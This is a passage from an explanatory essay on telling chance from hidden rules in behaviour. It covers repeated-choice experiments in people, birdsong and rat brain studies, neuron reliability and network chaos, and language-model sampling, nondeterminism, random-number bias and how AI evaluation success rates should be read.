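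In long games, where people had six choices ahead of them, they picked the machine with the lower average payout more often than in short games. They also more often chose differently when given the same problem twice. In both long and short games, the rate of differing choices was above zero but below the rate for independent draws. So neither a fixed response to the four payouts nor independent chance can explain all the variation.

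To find how often independent draws would disagree, the researchers applied 2p(1 − p) separately to games with different gaps between the machines' average payouts, because a single overall figure would have been misleading. Suppose someone picks the worse machine 10% of the time when the gap is wide and 40% of the time when it is narrow, and both kinds of game are equally common. With independent draws, she would disagree with herself on 18% of wide-gap games and 48% of narrow-gap games, or 33% overall. Applying the formula to her average of 25% would give 37.5%. A researcher who used that figure would think a hidden rule was making her more consistent, when the only cause was the known gap in payouts.

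Wang and Wilson then fitted a model in which a person picks the right-hand machine whenever

ΔR + A × ΔI + b + n_det + n_ran

is above zero. ΔR is how much more the right-hand machine has paid on average. ΔI records which machine she has seen less of, and A is how much she values learning about it. Her general preference for one side is b. The last two terms cover everything else. The first of them, n_det, is the same both times a game appears, and n_ran takes a new value each time. If she gave extra weight to the most recent payout, for example, the effect would belong in n_det, because the model has no other place for it and it would recur with the same payouts.

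The stimulus-driven term, n_det, accounted for 14.25% of the variance of these last two terms (95% interval 4.9% to 28.8%). The researchers therefore say that at least 14% of the variability is stimulus-driven and up to 86% may be random. "At least" is a little too strong, since the interval extends down to about 5%.

The true stimulus-driven share could also be much higher than 14%. When the researchers simulated players with known amounts of both kinds of variation, their method recovered the standard deviation of n_ran almost exactly but underestimated that of n_det by about 32%. If it underestimated n_det by as much for the real players, a rough correction would raise the share to about 27%.

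The share also depends on what else the model includes. When Wang and Wilson deliberately left out the effect of having seen more of one machine, the estimate of n_det rose and n_ran stayed the same. This is good evidence that the method detects rules missing from the model. A model that included more of people's rules would give a smaller n_det, so 14% is not a fixed property of their minds.

Both terms grew by about the same factor when people had six choices ahead of them. If the brain helped people explore just by adding more chance, only n_ran should have grown. Wang and Wilson suggest that people instead gave less weight to the payouts. Suppose the right-hand machine has paid 10 points more, and the two noise terms add up to −6. The total is 4, so the person picks the right-hand machine. If she gives the payouts half as much weight, the total is 5 − 6 = −1, and she picks the other one.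 Doubling everything gives 10 − 12 = −2, which leads to the same choice. Halving the weight of the payouts is therefore equivalent to doubling both kinds of noise. On this explanation, a person's choices can become more variable without any more chance in her mind. They note that more direct measurements of the brain are needed to confirm this explanation.

### Imprecise reasoning or the wrong calculation

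Variation can enter when a person perceives a problem, works out the answer or responds. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) designed a task to separate these stages. People saw 2 to 16 tilted patterns, called cards, at about three a second. The cards came from one of two or three decks, each with its own typical tilt, and people had to say which deck it was. An ideal reasoner would work out how strongly each card favours each deck and add up the results.

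People did worse than this, and their departures from ideal choices grew roughly in proportion to the number of cards. Noise in the response can't explain the growth, because a person responds only once however many cards she has seen. Noise in perception could grow with the number of cards, but people would have had to misjudge tilts by about 20 degrees to explain the results. When the researchers sometimes asked about the last card alone in a second experiment, people could tell tilts apart to within about 2.4 degrees. Drugowitsch and colleagues concluded that around 90% of the variability arose while people were weighing and combining the evidence.

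In a third experiment, people saw every sequence twice, again without being told. If they reasoned by a fixed but faulty method, they should have made the same mistakes both times. Such fixed biases explained 33% of the departure from ideal choices with two decks and 37% with three. About two thirds was residual variability, the variation that remains when the stimulus is identical. Perception and response contributed less than a tenth of the total, so most of the residual variability came from the reasoning itself.

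The researchers identified some of the fixed biases. People gave too much weight to the latest cards and to tilts near the horizontal or vertical. To confirm the first bias, the researchers sometimes repeated a sequence with its cards in a different order. The order makes no difference to an ideal reasoner, but people gave the same answer less often when the cards were reordered than when the sequence was repeated exactly.

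This one third and Wang and Wilson's 14% measure different things. Drugowitsch and colleagues started from ideal reasoning, so every bias counts towards the fixed part. Wang and Wilson's model already included preferences for information and for one side, so their 14% covers only what the model left out.

The results bear on the claim in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) that much of the variation in behaviour, and probably most of it in complex tasks, comes from fixed calculations that don't suit the problem. In the paper's example, a politician receives two polls every week, one of 900 people and one of 100. The best estimate of her support gives the first poll nine times as much weight as the second. If her true support stays at 60%, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If she takes a simple average because she doesn't know the sizes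 of the polls, the standard deviation is about 2.6 points. The averaging involves no chance, but it makes her estimate vary more because it gives too much weight to the less reliable poll.

A repeated-input test would expose this mistake, since the same two polls always have the same average. It would also expose some of the strategies that Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, found in a similar task. People saw a few coloured balls and had to say which of two jars they came from. In the hardest version, red balls might make up 20% of one jar and 10% of the other. Some people seemed to consider only whether any ball of the rare colour had appeared. With one red ball out of two, this rule correctly picks the jar with more red. With one out of ten, it still picks that jar, although the other is more likely. Someone who follows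 this rule may look erratic to a researcher who expects people to count the balls.

Two thirds of the departure from ideal choices in the card task did not recur, so a fixed but wrong response to the cards can't be the main explanation for it. But Beck and colleagues also described how a wrong calculation can amplify a small amount of real noise. They simulated two detectors that judged the tilt of a striped patch after slight internal noise had disturbed the image. One was tuned to the correct stripe width and the other to stripes half as wide. The badly tuned detector's output had a standard deviation 54 times as large, and the researchers attributed more than 98% of its variability to the wrong tuning.

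Without the internal noise, however, neither detector's output would have varied. Because the noise changes every time, a repeated-input test would count all of this variability as residual. The two thirds that Drugowitsch and colleagues found could therefore be a small amount of random noise that an unsuitable calculation has greatly amplified. It makes little sense to divide such variability between chance and the wrong rule, because removing either would remove nearly all of it.

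### Repeated gambles and useful noise

People choosing between gambles usually see all the sums and probabilities in print, so noise in perception should play almost no part. When they face the same choice again, they still reverse about a quarter of their decisions between options that are close in value, but very few when one option dominates the other. Some of these reversals could come from a gradual change of taste. People tend to become more cautious as they repeat the same choices, and this shift will change some of their answers even if their taste fully determines their choice at every moment.

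Sanborn and colleagues describe an analysis that allowed for this drift and found that more than 14% of repeated answers were still inconsistent. The 14% in the slot-machine study measured something different, the share of variance that recurred with the stimulus. If people departed from a favourite answer equally often on every question, a departure rate of only about 7.6% would produce 14% inconsistency, because the departure could occur on either of the two occasions. In another experiment, people answered the same questions in the same order many times, so each question always followed the same one and most learning should have been over by the end. Their answers still differed substantially between the eleventh and twelfth rounds.

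If the mind reasons by sampling, as Sanborn and colleagues propose, such inconsistency is a by-product. Suppose someone's knowledge supports "yes" with a weight of 70%, and she draws a few independent samples and answers with the majority:

| Samples drawn | Chance of answering "yes" | Disagreement when asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 3% |

A person who draws one sample before answering is quick but very inconsistent. With 25 samples she is nearly always consistent, but she needs more time or effort. How inconsistent she is depends on when she stops sampling, and she relies on the random draws to reach any answer.

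In the fuller version of the proposal, each sample starts from the last, as in the sampler for people's heights, so the samples are not independent. This also explains why deviations in people's judgements resemble earlier deviations and are occasionally very large. Adding independent, bell-shaped noise to a fixed calculation would produce neither pattern, so these patterns are some evidence for the proposal beyond the inconsistency itself.

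Noise could also be worth tolerating without being useful. In *Efficiently irrational*, Glimcher (2022) argues that inconsistent choices reflect an optimal trade-off between how precisely the brain represents values and the energy this precision requires. On that view, people would be better off without the noise if removing it took no energy. A disagreement rate can't show which explanation is right, since both predict that people will be inconsistent when the options are close and a more precise answer would take more effort than it is worth.

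### What counts as residual variability

Wang and Wilson call n_ran "random noise", but they define it as everything that doesn't recur when the stimulus is repeated. They say it could include where people look, and whether they are fidgeting or scratching their noses. It also includes the effects of earlier games. If a person avoids the left-hand machine because it just gave her a poor reward in a different game, she may be following a strict rule, yet her choice will probably change when the same game returns after a better result.

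Learning and tiredness have similar effects, since they slightly change the person's state between the two answers. Drugowitsch and colleagues checked for slow changes by comparing pairs of sequences that were close together in the experiment with pairs that were far apart. If people's methods had drifted, the distant pairs should have shown more residual variability, but the researchers found no significant difference. This makes slow drift an unlikely explanation for the two thirds, though it doesn't exclude a state that changes completely from one trial to the next.

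Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026), in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, studied one such state. Six people looked for faint targets, for 6,020 trials each, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their alpha rhythm, a wave of brain activity that repeats about ten times a second. Each person detected targets best during a particular part of the wave, and their answers to two identical images agreed more often when both images had appeared during that part. The increase was only about one or two percentage points, so the alpha rhythm explains little of the residual variability, but an experimenter without electrodes could not have distinguished even this part from chance.

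An unrecorded state could in principle explain all of this variation. Suppose a person always picks A if a problem appears during the first 70% of a breath and B if it appears later, and the problems appear at moments unrelated to her breathing. She will then pick A 70% of the time. When a problem returns, she will be at an unrelated point in a different breath, so her two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. Independent random draws would differ at the same rate, and more repetitions would not distinguish them from her rule. Yet an experimenter who measured her breathing could predict every answer. Residual variability therefore usually gives only an upper limit on how much of the variation is random.

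Memory can make even the upper limit too low. Suppose someone answers each new problem with an independent random draw, but recognises half of the problems when they return and repeats her earlier answers to those. Her answers will differ on 21% of the problems, and the experimenter will conclude that something in the problems fixes half of her choices. Researchers therefore hide the repeated problems among other trials or wait before presenting them. Noise has the same effect if it persists through both presentations.

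### If the answers always agreed

Suppose a person answers 65 problems twice and gives the same answer to each problem both times. The calculation used earlier for identical responses then excludes disagreement rates above about 4.5% with 95% confidence. If she departs from her favourite answer equally often on every problem, she does so at most about 2.3% of the time.

If people always gave the same answer both times, that would be strong evidence against chance that acts anew on each attempt and changes the final answer. Chance could still affect the steps leading to the answer, because a random search may always end in the same place and a large group of unreliable units may nearly always reach the same majority.

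Getting the same answer twice would not show that the first answer followed from the problem, because a person might toss a mental coin for each new problem and then repeat the result from memory. The experimenter can test this by using the answers she has to predict the person's answers to new problems. If her predictions succeed, that is evidence against remembered coin tosses, since the tosses would not depend on what the problems contain. If they fail, the question stays open, because a complicated rule could also give perfectly repeatable answers that nobody can predict for new problems, as Turing's program did with its sixteen-figure numbers.

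## Recording from the brain and silencing parts of it

Giving a person the same problem repeatedly can show how much of their behaviour the problem does not determine, but not where the remaining variation comes from. To find its source, researchers record from nerve cells while an animal behaves, or silence part of its brain and see what changes. They have had the most success with a bird whose song hardly varies.

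### The finch's song

A young male zebra finch learns to sing by copying an older bird. At first his notes vary widely between attempts. As an adult, he sings almost the same sequence of sounds every time, especially to a female.

Yet the adult's brain contains an area, LMAN (the lateral magnocellular nucleus of the nidopallium), whose activity differs from one performance to the next. LMAN sends signals to a motor area that controls the song. Kao, Doupe and Brainard (2005), in *Contributions of an avian basal ganglia-forebrain circuit to real-time modulation of song*, stimulated LMAN electrically while adult finches sang, and the song changed immediately. Normally, both LMAN's activity and the song vary more when a male sings alone than when he sings to a female. After the researchers destroyed LMAN, the song no longer varied more when he sang alone.

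In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) silenced LMAN in young birds for a few hours by injecting a poison that stops nerve cells from firing. The birds usually sang again within about an hour. The researchers compared ten performances of each syllable before the injection with ten afterwards, using a score on which 0 means the performances are identical and 1 means they differ as much as syllables from unrelated birds. Across 25 syllables from six birds, the average score fell from 0.46 to 0.26, and every syllable became less variable. With LMAN silenced, the young birds sang more uniformly than adults singing alone. By the next day, their song was as variable as before.

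The speed of the change matters because earlier researchers had destroyed LMAN permanently and often waited days for the birds to sing, and the motor area might have rewired itself by then. Ölveczky and colleagues also tried a drug that silences cells but spares nerve fibres passing through the area. It had a similar but shorter effect, because that drug wears off sooner. Injecting the poison into a neighbouring area did not significantly change how much the syllables varied.

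They also recorded from 17 cells that carry signals from LMAN to the motor area. The correlation between a cell's firing in one performance and its firing in another averaged only 0.05, compared with 0.90 for cells in the motor area of adult birds. So the rest of the young bird's song system can already produce a regular song, and LMAN makes the song vary.

LMAN still fires irregularly in adults, but Ölveczky and colleagues suggest that its influence on the motor area weakens as the bird grows up. Someone who heard only the adult's song might therefore miss this source of variation. For example, suppose the pitch of a note is 600 hertz plus g times a fluctuation with a standard deviation of 20 hertz, where g is the strength of LMAN's influence. If g falls from 1 to 0.1, the standard deviation of the pitch falls from 20 hertz to 2, although the fluctuation is as large as ever. The arithmetic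 of pooled units and wide margins had already shown that regular behaviour can hide a source of variation, and in the finch researchers have found such a source and switched it off.

Firing in 13 of the 17 cells was related to the song only weakly, but more closely than expected by chance, so these results don't make LMAN a source of randomness.

*Auditory synapses to song premotor neurons are gated off during vocalization* cites earlier experiments to identify LMAN as the source of variations that push the song in a useful direction when researchers disturb what the bird hears. LMAN therefore seems to steer the song as well as vary it. Ölveczky and colleagues don't determine whether the variation comes from chance at synapses, irregular signals adding up, or the collective activity of many cells. They also can't rule out that LMAN only regulates chance processes in the motor area.

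Not all the variation in birdsong depends on LMAN, either. Even adult Bengalese finches sometimes follow the same syllable with different ones. Fujimoto and Hasegawa (2023) found in *Reversible inhibition of the basal ganglia prolongs repetitive vocalization* that inhibiting LMAN, or another area in the same circuit, only weakly affected which syllable came next at these points. The choice of syllable must depend mostly on other parts of the brain.

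### How long a rat will wait

Rats are a harder case, because their behaviour varies widely and researchers have to work out how much of it they can predict. Murakami, Shteingart and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct Sources of Deterministic and Stochastic Components of Action Timing Decisions*, trained rats to wait with their snouts in a port. A rat that left after the first tone could collect a little water, and one that waited for a second tone, which came after an unpredictable delay, got more. The rats gave up before the second tone on 59% of trials, and the standard deviation of a rat's waiting times was about half their average.

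Murakami and colleagues tried to predict each wait from the rat's earlier waits and rewards. A rat tended to wait longer if it had recently waited a long time or received a large reward. Across 33 rats, this history explained about 11% of the variation in waiting times. The researchers call the predictable part deterministic and the rest stochastic, but they acknowledge that influences missing from their model might explain some of the stochastic part.

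They then recorded from two connected areas at the front of the brain, the medial prefrontal cortex and the secondary motor cortex. Cells in both areas tracked the predictable tendency to wait a longer or shorter time, but only the motor area clearly tracked how long the rat actually waited. In 11% of the motor area's cells, for instance, activity climbed to a threshold at a time that predicted when the rat would leave. None of the 126 prefrontal cells did this. The researchers concluded that the prefrontal area supplies a slowly changing tendency, and that the unpredictable part is added somewhere between the prefrontal area and the motor area's output.

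Some of the motor area's activity differed between long and short waits even before the rat began to wait. An observer who could see this activity as well as the rat's history could therefore predict the wait better than one who knew only the history. Variation that looks random from outside can thus be partly determined in the brain before the animal acts. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025), researchers similarly decoded when mice planned to lick on individual trials.

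When Murakami and colleagues silenced the rats' motor area, all six rats changed how long they waited, some waiting longer and others less, but their waits remained about as variable from trial to trial. If the motor area generated the unpredictable part, silencing it should have made the waits more uniform, as silencing LMAN did for the finches' song. The motor area may merely reflect variation that arises elsewhere. Or it may normally generate the variation, with other circuits taking over and adding their own when it is silenced. The rats also became less likely to collect the water they had earned, which suggests that different circuits were controlling them.

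### An opponent that looks for patterns

In the waiting task, the rats gained nothing by being unpredictable. *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014) describes a task that rewarded unpredictability. A computer used a rat's earlier choices to try to predict which of two ports it would choose next, and the rat could earn a reward only by choosing the port the computer had not predicted. Random choices would earn a reward half the time.

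Against the weakest of three computer opponents, the rats earned a reward on about 42% of trials in their first session, and some later reached as much as 60%. A random player can't expect more than 50%, so those rats must have exploited the computer's predictions. The strongest opponent combined many weak trends in a rat's behaviour into one prediction, and would have held the rats to about 31% if they had chosen as they did against the weakest. But the rats chose more irregularly against it and earned about as much as before.

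To test whether the rats were still learning from their rewards, the researchers secretly changed the game so that one pattern, such as left, left, right, always earned a reward. A rat that repeated the pattern perfectly would be rewarded on 33% of trials, and one that chose randomly on about 16%. Rats that had faced the middle opponent reached about 24% by the third session. Those that had faced the strongest averaged 14.5%, although they had produced the rewarded pattern about as often as the other group in the first session. These rats seemed to be ignoring the results of their choices.

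A complicated rule that still used those results might have explained this, so Tervo and colleagues simulated learners that always picked whichever port had brought more reward after the same recent choices. None matched both the rats' good performance against the strongest opponent and their poor performance with the hidden pattern, unless the researchers withheld the results from them in the second task.

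The change depended on the anterior cingulate cortex, an area that helps animals use experience to guide their choices. This area receives the chemical signal noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem. When the researchers strengthened this input, the rats stopped using what they had learned. They started using it again when the researchers weakened the input.

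The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, where the team worked, describes the rats in the first mode as making "random selections". But the experiments show only that these choices no longer depended on recent rewards, which would also be true of a pseudorandom generator's output. The researchers found a switch that determines whether experience guides a rat's choices, but this doesn't explain how the rat chooses without that guidance.

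People may have a similar switch. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* reports that players of a competitive game made more random-looking choices after losing, and that those who did so more were less successful. The researchers suggest that choosing this way could still be a safe fallback against a strong opponent.

### Sources and amplifiers

Even if silencing a brain area makes behaviour more uniform, that area may only pass on variation that began elsewhere. Turning off an amplifier stops the hiss from a loudspeaker even if the hiss began in the microphone. LMAN is the last stage of a circuit that runs through several other areas, so its irregular firing could begin in any of them.

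Damage can also affect different kinds of variability differently. Mansouri, Buckley and Tanaka (2024), in *Mapping causal links between prefrontal cortical regions and intra-individual behavioral variability*, studied 21 macaques, some with damage to particular frontal areas. Those with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex had less variable response times but adapted less well to changing rules. In Tervo's rats, however, choices became more variable when the same area stopped guiding them. These results are compatible, since an animal's response times can become more regular while its choices become less so. But they make it hard to regard the area as the brain's source of randomness.

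Experimenters can also add variability to choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that a weak electric current in the orbitofrontal cortex made monkeys' choices more variable without changing their response times or making them fail more trials. This is evidence that the area helps to compare the options, but it doesn't show that the area normally makes choices vary.

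### Replaying a current into one cell

If the source of variation is an area of the brain, an experimenter can test whether its cells fire at random by giving a single cell the same electrical input repeatedly, as in the replayed-voltage experiment that Glimcher reviewed.

In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into cells in slices of rat cortex. The timing of a cell's pulses varied between repetitions when the current was constant, but when it fluctuated like the cell's natural input, the pulses came at the same times to within a millisecond.

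A constant current leaves more room for small disturbances, such as those from channel proteins that open and close at random in the cell's membrane. A cell fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, so an error in the voltage shifts the pulse by roughly

time error = voltage error / speed at which the voltage rises.

If the error is 0.2 millivolts and the voltage rises by 0.02 millivolts per millisecond, the pulse may come 10 milliseconds early or late. If the voltage rises a hundred times faster, the same error shifts the pulse by only 0.1 milliseconds. Precise firing therefore doesn't show that the cell is free of noise. *A Computational Study of Spike Time Reliability* adds that the imprecise firing may also come from differences in the cell's state when the current begins, and those differences needn't involve chance.

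A cell's pulses can lose their precise timing even when the current fluctuates. In *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics*, researchers gradually made the fluctuations larger. The pulses kept their timing over wide ranges of fluctuation size, but at certain sizes a tiny change in the current shifted them a great deal. Near those sizes, the same cell could produce several different patterns. This resembles a choice between nearly equal options, where a little noise can change the result.

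*Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* attributes most of the variability in the living brain to the activity of the surrounding network, because isolated cells can be so reliable. Some also comes from behaviour that experimenters haven't tracked. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice feeling an object with their whiskers, and noted exactly when each whisker touched it (*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*). More than 70% of the pulses came in brief periods just after a touch, and the number of pulses per touch often varied as little as it could.

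Even when a cell's pulse count has the smallest possible variance, it can be hard to predict. A cell that averages half a pulse per touch can't fire half a pulse, so its variance is smallest when it fires once on half the touches and not at all on the rest. That variance is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a Poisson process with the same average, but whether the cell fires on the next touch may still be as uncertain as a coin toss.

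### Chaos and noisy synapses

Because single cells respond reliably, the next place to look for the source of irregular firing is their inputs, which come mostly from other cells. In the 1990s, Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky showed that a network can produce irregular firing without any noise. In their model, each cell receives strong signals that push it towards firing and equally strong signals that hold it back. Suppose that an average of 500 signals of each kind reach a cell in a short period, and that each signal of the first kind adds one unit while each of the second subtracts one. The average total is zero, but if the signals arrive independently, the total typically differs from zero by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The cell fires when the total is high enough. Its inputs are irregular because the other cells fire irregularly for the same reason.

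Such a network can be chaotic, meaning that it follows a fixed rule but tiny differences in its state grow quickly. In the model in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output cells follow a fixed rule, yet their pulses look almost like those of independent Poisson processes, in which pulses occur by chance. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the gaps between pulses equals their average. In the model, the ratio of the standard deviation to the average was 0.97 while the network took in noisy signals and 1.06 while it held a memory without outside noise.

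The other explanation, unreliable release of transmitter at synapses, is compatible with this one, because a chaotic network would amplify any noise its synapses produced. In 2010, Michael London and colleagues measured this amplification in the cortex of living rats and estimated that one extra pulse in one cell causes about 28 extra pulses in the cells it connects to. If each extra pulse caused 28 more, there would be almost 22,000 at the third step, although inhibition limits such growth in a real brain.

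London and colleagues inferred that the cortex contains a great deal of variation that carries no information, which they called noise. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often cells fire rather than exactly when. Their claim is about what information other parts of the brain can get from the variation. A network with no randomness could amplify an extra pulse just as much, so the experiment shows that the cortex is sensitive to small disturbances, but not that the disturbances are random.

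More recent work suggests that the effects of a few pulses can remain detectable against background activity. In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* (2025), researchers used light to make a single cell fire in awake mice. Activity spread widely through the surrounding network, and the researchers could work out from it which cell they had stimulated, despite large ongoing fluctuations.

In a computer model, one can separate chaos from synaptic noise by restarting the network in exactly the same state. A model without noise will then repeat itself exactly, however chaotic it is. Nobody can return a living brain to an earlier state, so a chaotic network there might respond differently to the same picture even without noise.

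As with the flies, reducing the noise would not settle the matter. Even if an experimenter traced a rat's choice to a single synapse that failed to release its transmitter, she could still ask whether the positions and movements of the molecules there had determined the failure. A psychologist doesn't need the answer, because the choice would be random at the psychological level of description either way.

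## Judging a machine by its outputs

Nobody can trace a rat's choice through every molecule in its brain, but engineers know exactly where chance enters a language model because they programmed it in. Researchers can therefore use a language model to test whether regular behaviour shows that a mechanism involves no chance, and check the answer against the program.

A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the text so far, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A separate step, called sampling, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

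e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. When only two tokens are in the running and their scores differ by 2, the favourite has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2/T)):

| Temperature | Chance that the favourite wins | Chance that it wins ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 4% |
| 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 83% |
| 0.1 | All but about 2 times in a billion | Almost 100% |

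The program draws a token by chance in every row, and only the probabilities change. So a user who gets the same answer ten times can't conclude that sampling is off.

Even at temperature 1, random sampling rarely changes the output when one token scores far above the rest. If the top two scores differ by 10, the model picks the lower-scoring token about once in 22,000 draws. A model may therefore name the same capital of France every time but suggest a different name for a cat each time, even though it uses the same sampling step for both answers.

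This resembles the person whose choices were erratic only when her options were close. Suppose a program adds a random amount to each score, drawn from a lopsided bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution with its width set by T, and then always takes the highest total. It will pick each token with exactly the probability in the formula. This program is a random utility model, and it is observationally equivalent to one that makes a weighted draw among fixed scores. Only someone who reads the code can tell which method a machine uses.

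How regular the output looks also depends on what the observer records. If an answer has 200 tokens and the model picks the most likely token 99% of the time at each position, it will pick the most likely token all 200 times in only 13% of answers. The wording will usually differ from one answer to the next, though the facts may be the same every time.

### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then always give the same text, but it often doesn't. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Thinking Machines, the AI company where he works.

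The company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it first adds the two 4s together, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference like this can change which one scores higher, and all the text that follows then builds on a different token.

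Rounding doesn't explain why the order of addition should change between identical requests. Engineers at Thinking Machines repeatedly multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs these models, and got exactly the same result every time. This ruled out the explanation many engineers had given, that these processors do thousands of calculations at once and might finish them in a different order each time.

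The cause was other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the server splits up its sums. The batch size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. Given all the requests it is handling, the server is deterministic, but a user who sees only her own prompt can't predict the output from it. For her, the mechanism is therefore random by the definition used here.

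The engineers fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. The fix slows the software, and in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

A repeated-input test on the original server would have badly misled anyone who took the remaining variability as a measure of chance. Two texts picked at random from the 1,000 would match less than 8% of the time, since even the most common text made up only 7.8% of them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's responses. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write out long chains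 of intermediate steps before they answer, because a small rounding difference near the beginning can change the rest of the chain.

### Asking a model for a random number

Qwen3-235B, the model that gave 80 different texts with sampling off, is very regular with sampling on. *Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507 Behavioral Fingerprint*, a page of test results from July 2026, reports that when asked for a random number from 1 to 100 at temperature 1, the model answered 42 in 22 of 24 cases. Asked to toss a coin, it said heads 88% of the time. Someone comparing the 42s with the texts about Feynman would probably guess wrong about which involved a random draw.

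The sampling step works properly in such cases, but the scores it uses heavily favour one number. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that models prefer 42 because it is common in their training texts, and notes that other preferences seem to depend on a number's position. A higher temperature would reduce the bias but not remove it. If 42 has a probability of 92% and the other 99 numbers share the rest equally, doubling the temperature cuts the share of 42 to about 25%, still far above the 1% it would have if all 100 numbers were equally likely.

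Other researchers have found the same thing across many models. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, reports that models often respond almost deterministically to requests for random numbers, and that the numbers they return most often depend on the model and the language of the prompt. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions. When each of 1,000 numbers was requested separately, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical tests for every distribution. When all 1,000 were requested in a single response, the models did slightly better, with a median pass rate of 7%.

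The difference between the two set-ups makes sense given what the model can use in each. In separate requests, every number comes from the same scores, so only the draw can make them vary. In a single response, each new number also depends on the numbers already in the text, so the model can spread its answers out by avoiding earlier ones. This brings the frequencies closer to equal but doesn't make the order random. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that sequences of ten numbers came closer to equal frequencies than single numbers did, but that aligned models repeated numbers too rarely, as people do when they make up random sequences.

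A base model has been trained only to predict text. An aligned model has also been trained to be a helpful assistant. When asked for random whole numbers, aligned models strongly favoured 7, as people do, and deviated from equal frequencies roughly ten times as much as base models, or more. Both kinds use the same sampling step, so the further training must have made the scores more uneven.

Powerful models can produce good random numbers by writing and running a short program, or by working through the steps of a pseudorandom generator in their text. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* points out that they then have to carry the generator's stored number from one request to the next. They also have to avoid the common programming habit of fixing the seed, which would give the same numbers every time. A model that did all this would produce random-looking output even at temperature 0,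 with no contribution from its sampling step, the part that can really draw by chance.

### Success rates for runs and for tasks

People who test AI systems often summarise their results as a success rate, but the same rate can describe quite different kinds of behaviour. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, on a model made by Anthropic. One test was a simulated attack on a company's computer network, with 32 steps that the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

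The task was the same in all ten attempts, so the 30% is the success rate for whole runs, which can be low even if the model is very reliable at each step. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently 96.3% of the time, all of them would succeed in about 30% of runs. A long chain of steps can therefore turn small chances of failure into a large one, whereas a majority vote among unreliable units can make the whole reliable.

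Ten runs also leave the rate very uncertain. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If both versions had the same true rate and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, their totals would still differ by three or more over a third of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of an improvement.

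The research organisation METR reports a rate that covers many different tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR (2026) gives the formula behind the prediction. If t is the length of the task and h is the model's horizon, the predicted success rate is

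1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 50% of two-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks.

A model that succeeds 50% of the time on two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each task, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. METR says the truth is somewhere in between. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

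The next table compares three imaginary models with the same overall rate. The middle one resembles GPT-5, if we assume that each of its mixed tasks has a 50% chance.

| Model | Runs that succeed | Tasks solved at least once in eight runs | Pairs of runs on the same task with different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 50% chance | 50% | Almost 100% | 50% |
| A third always solved, a third never, a third at 50% | 50% | 67% | 17% |
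| Half always solved, half never | 50% | 50% | 0% |

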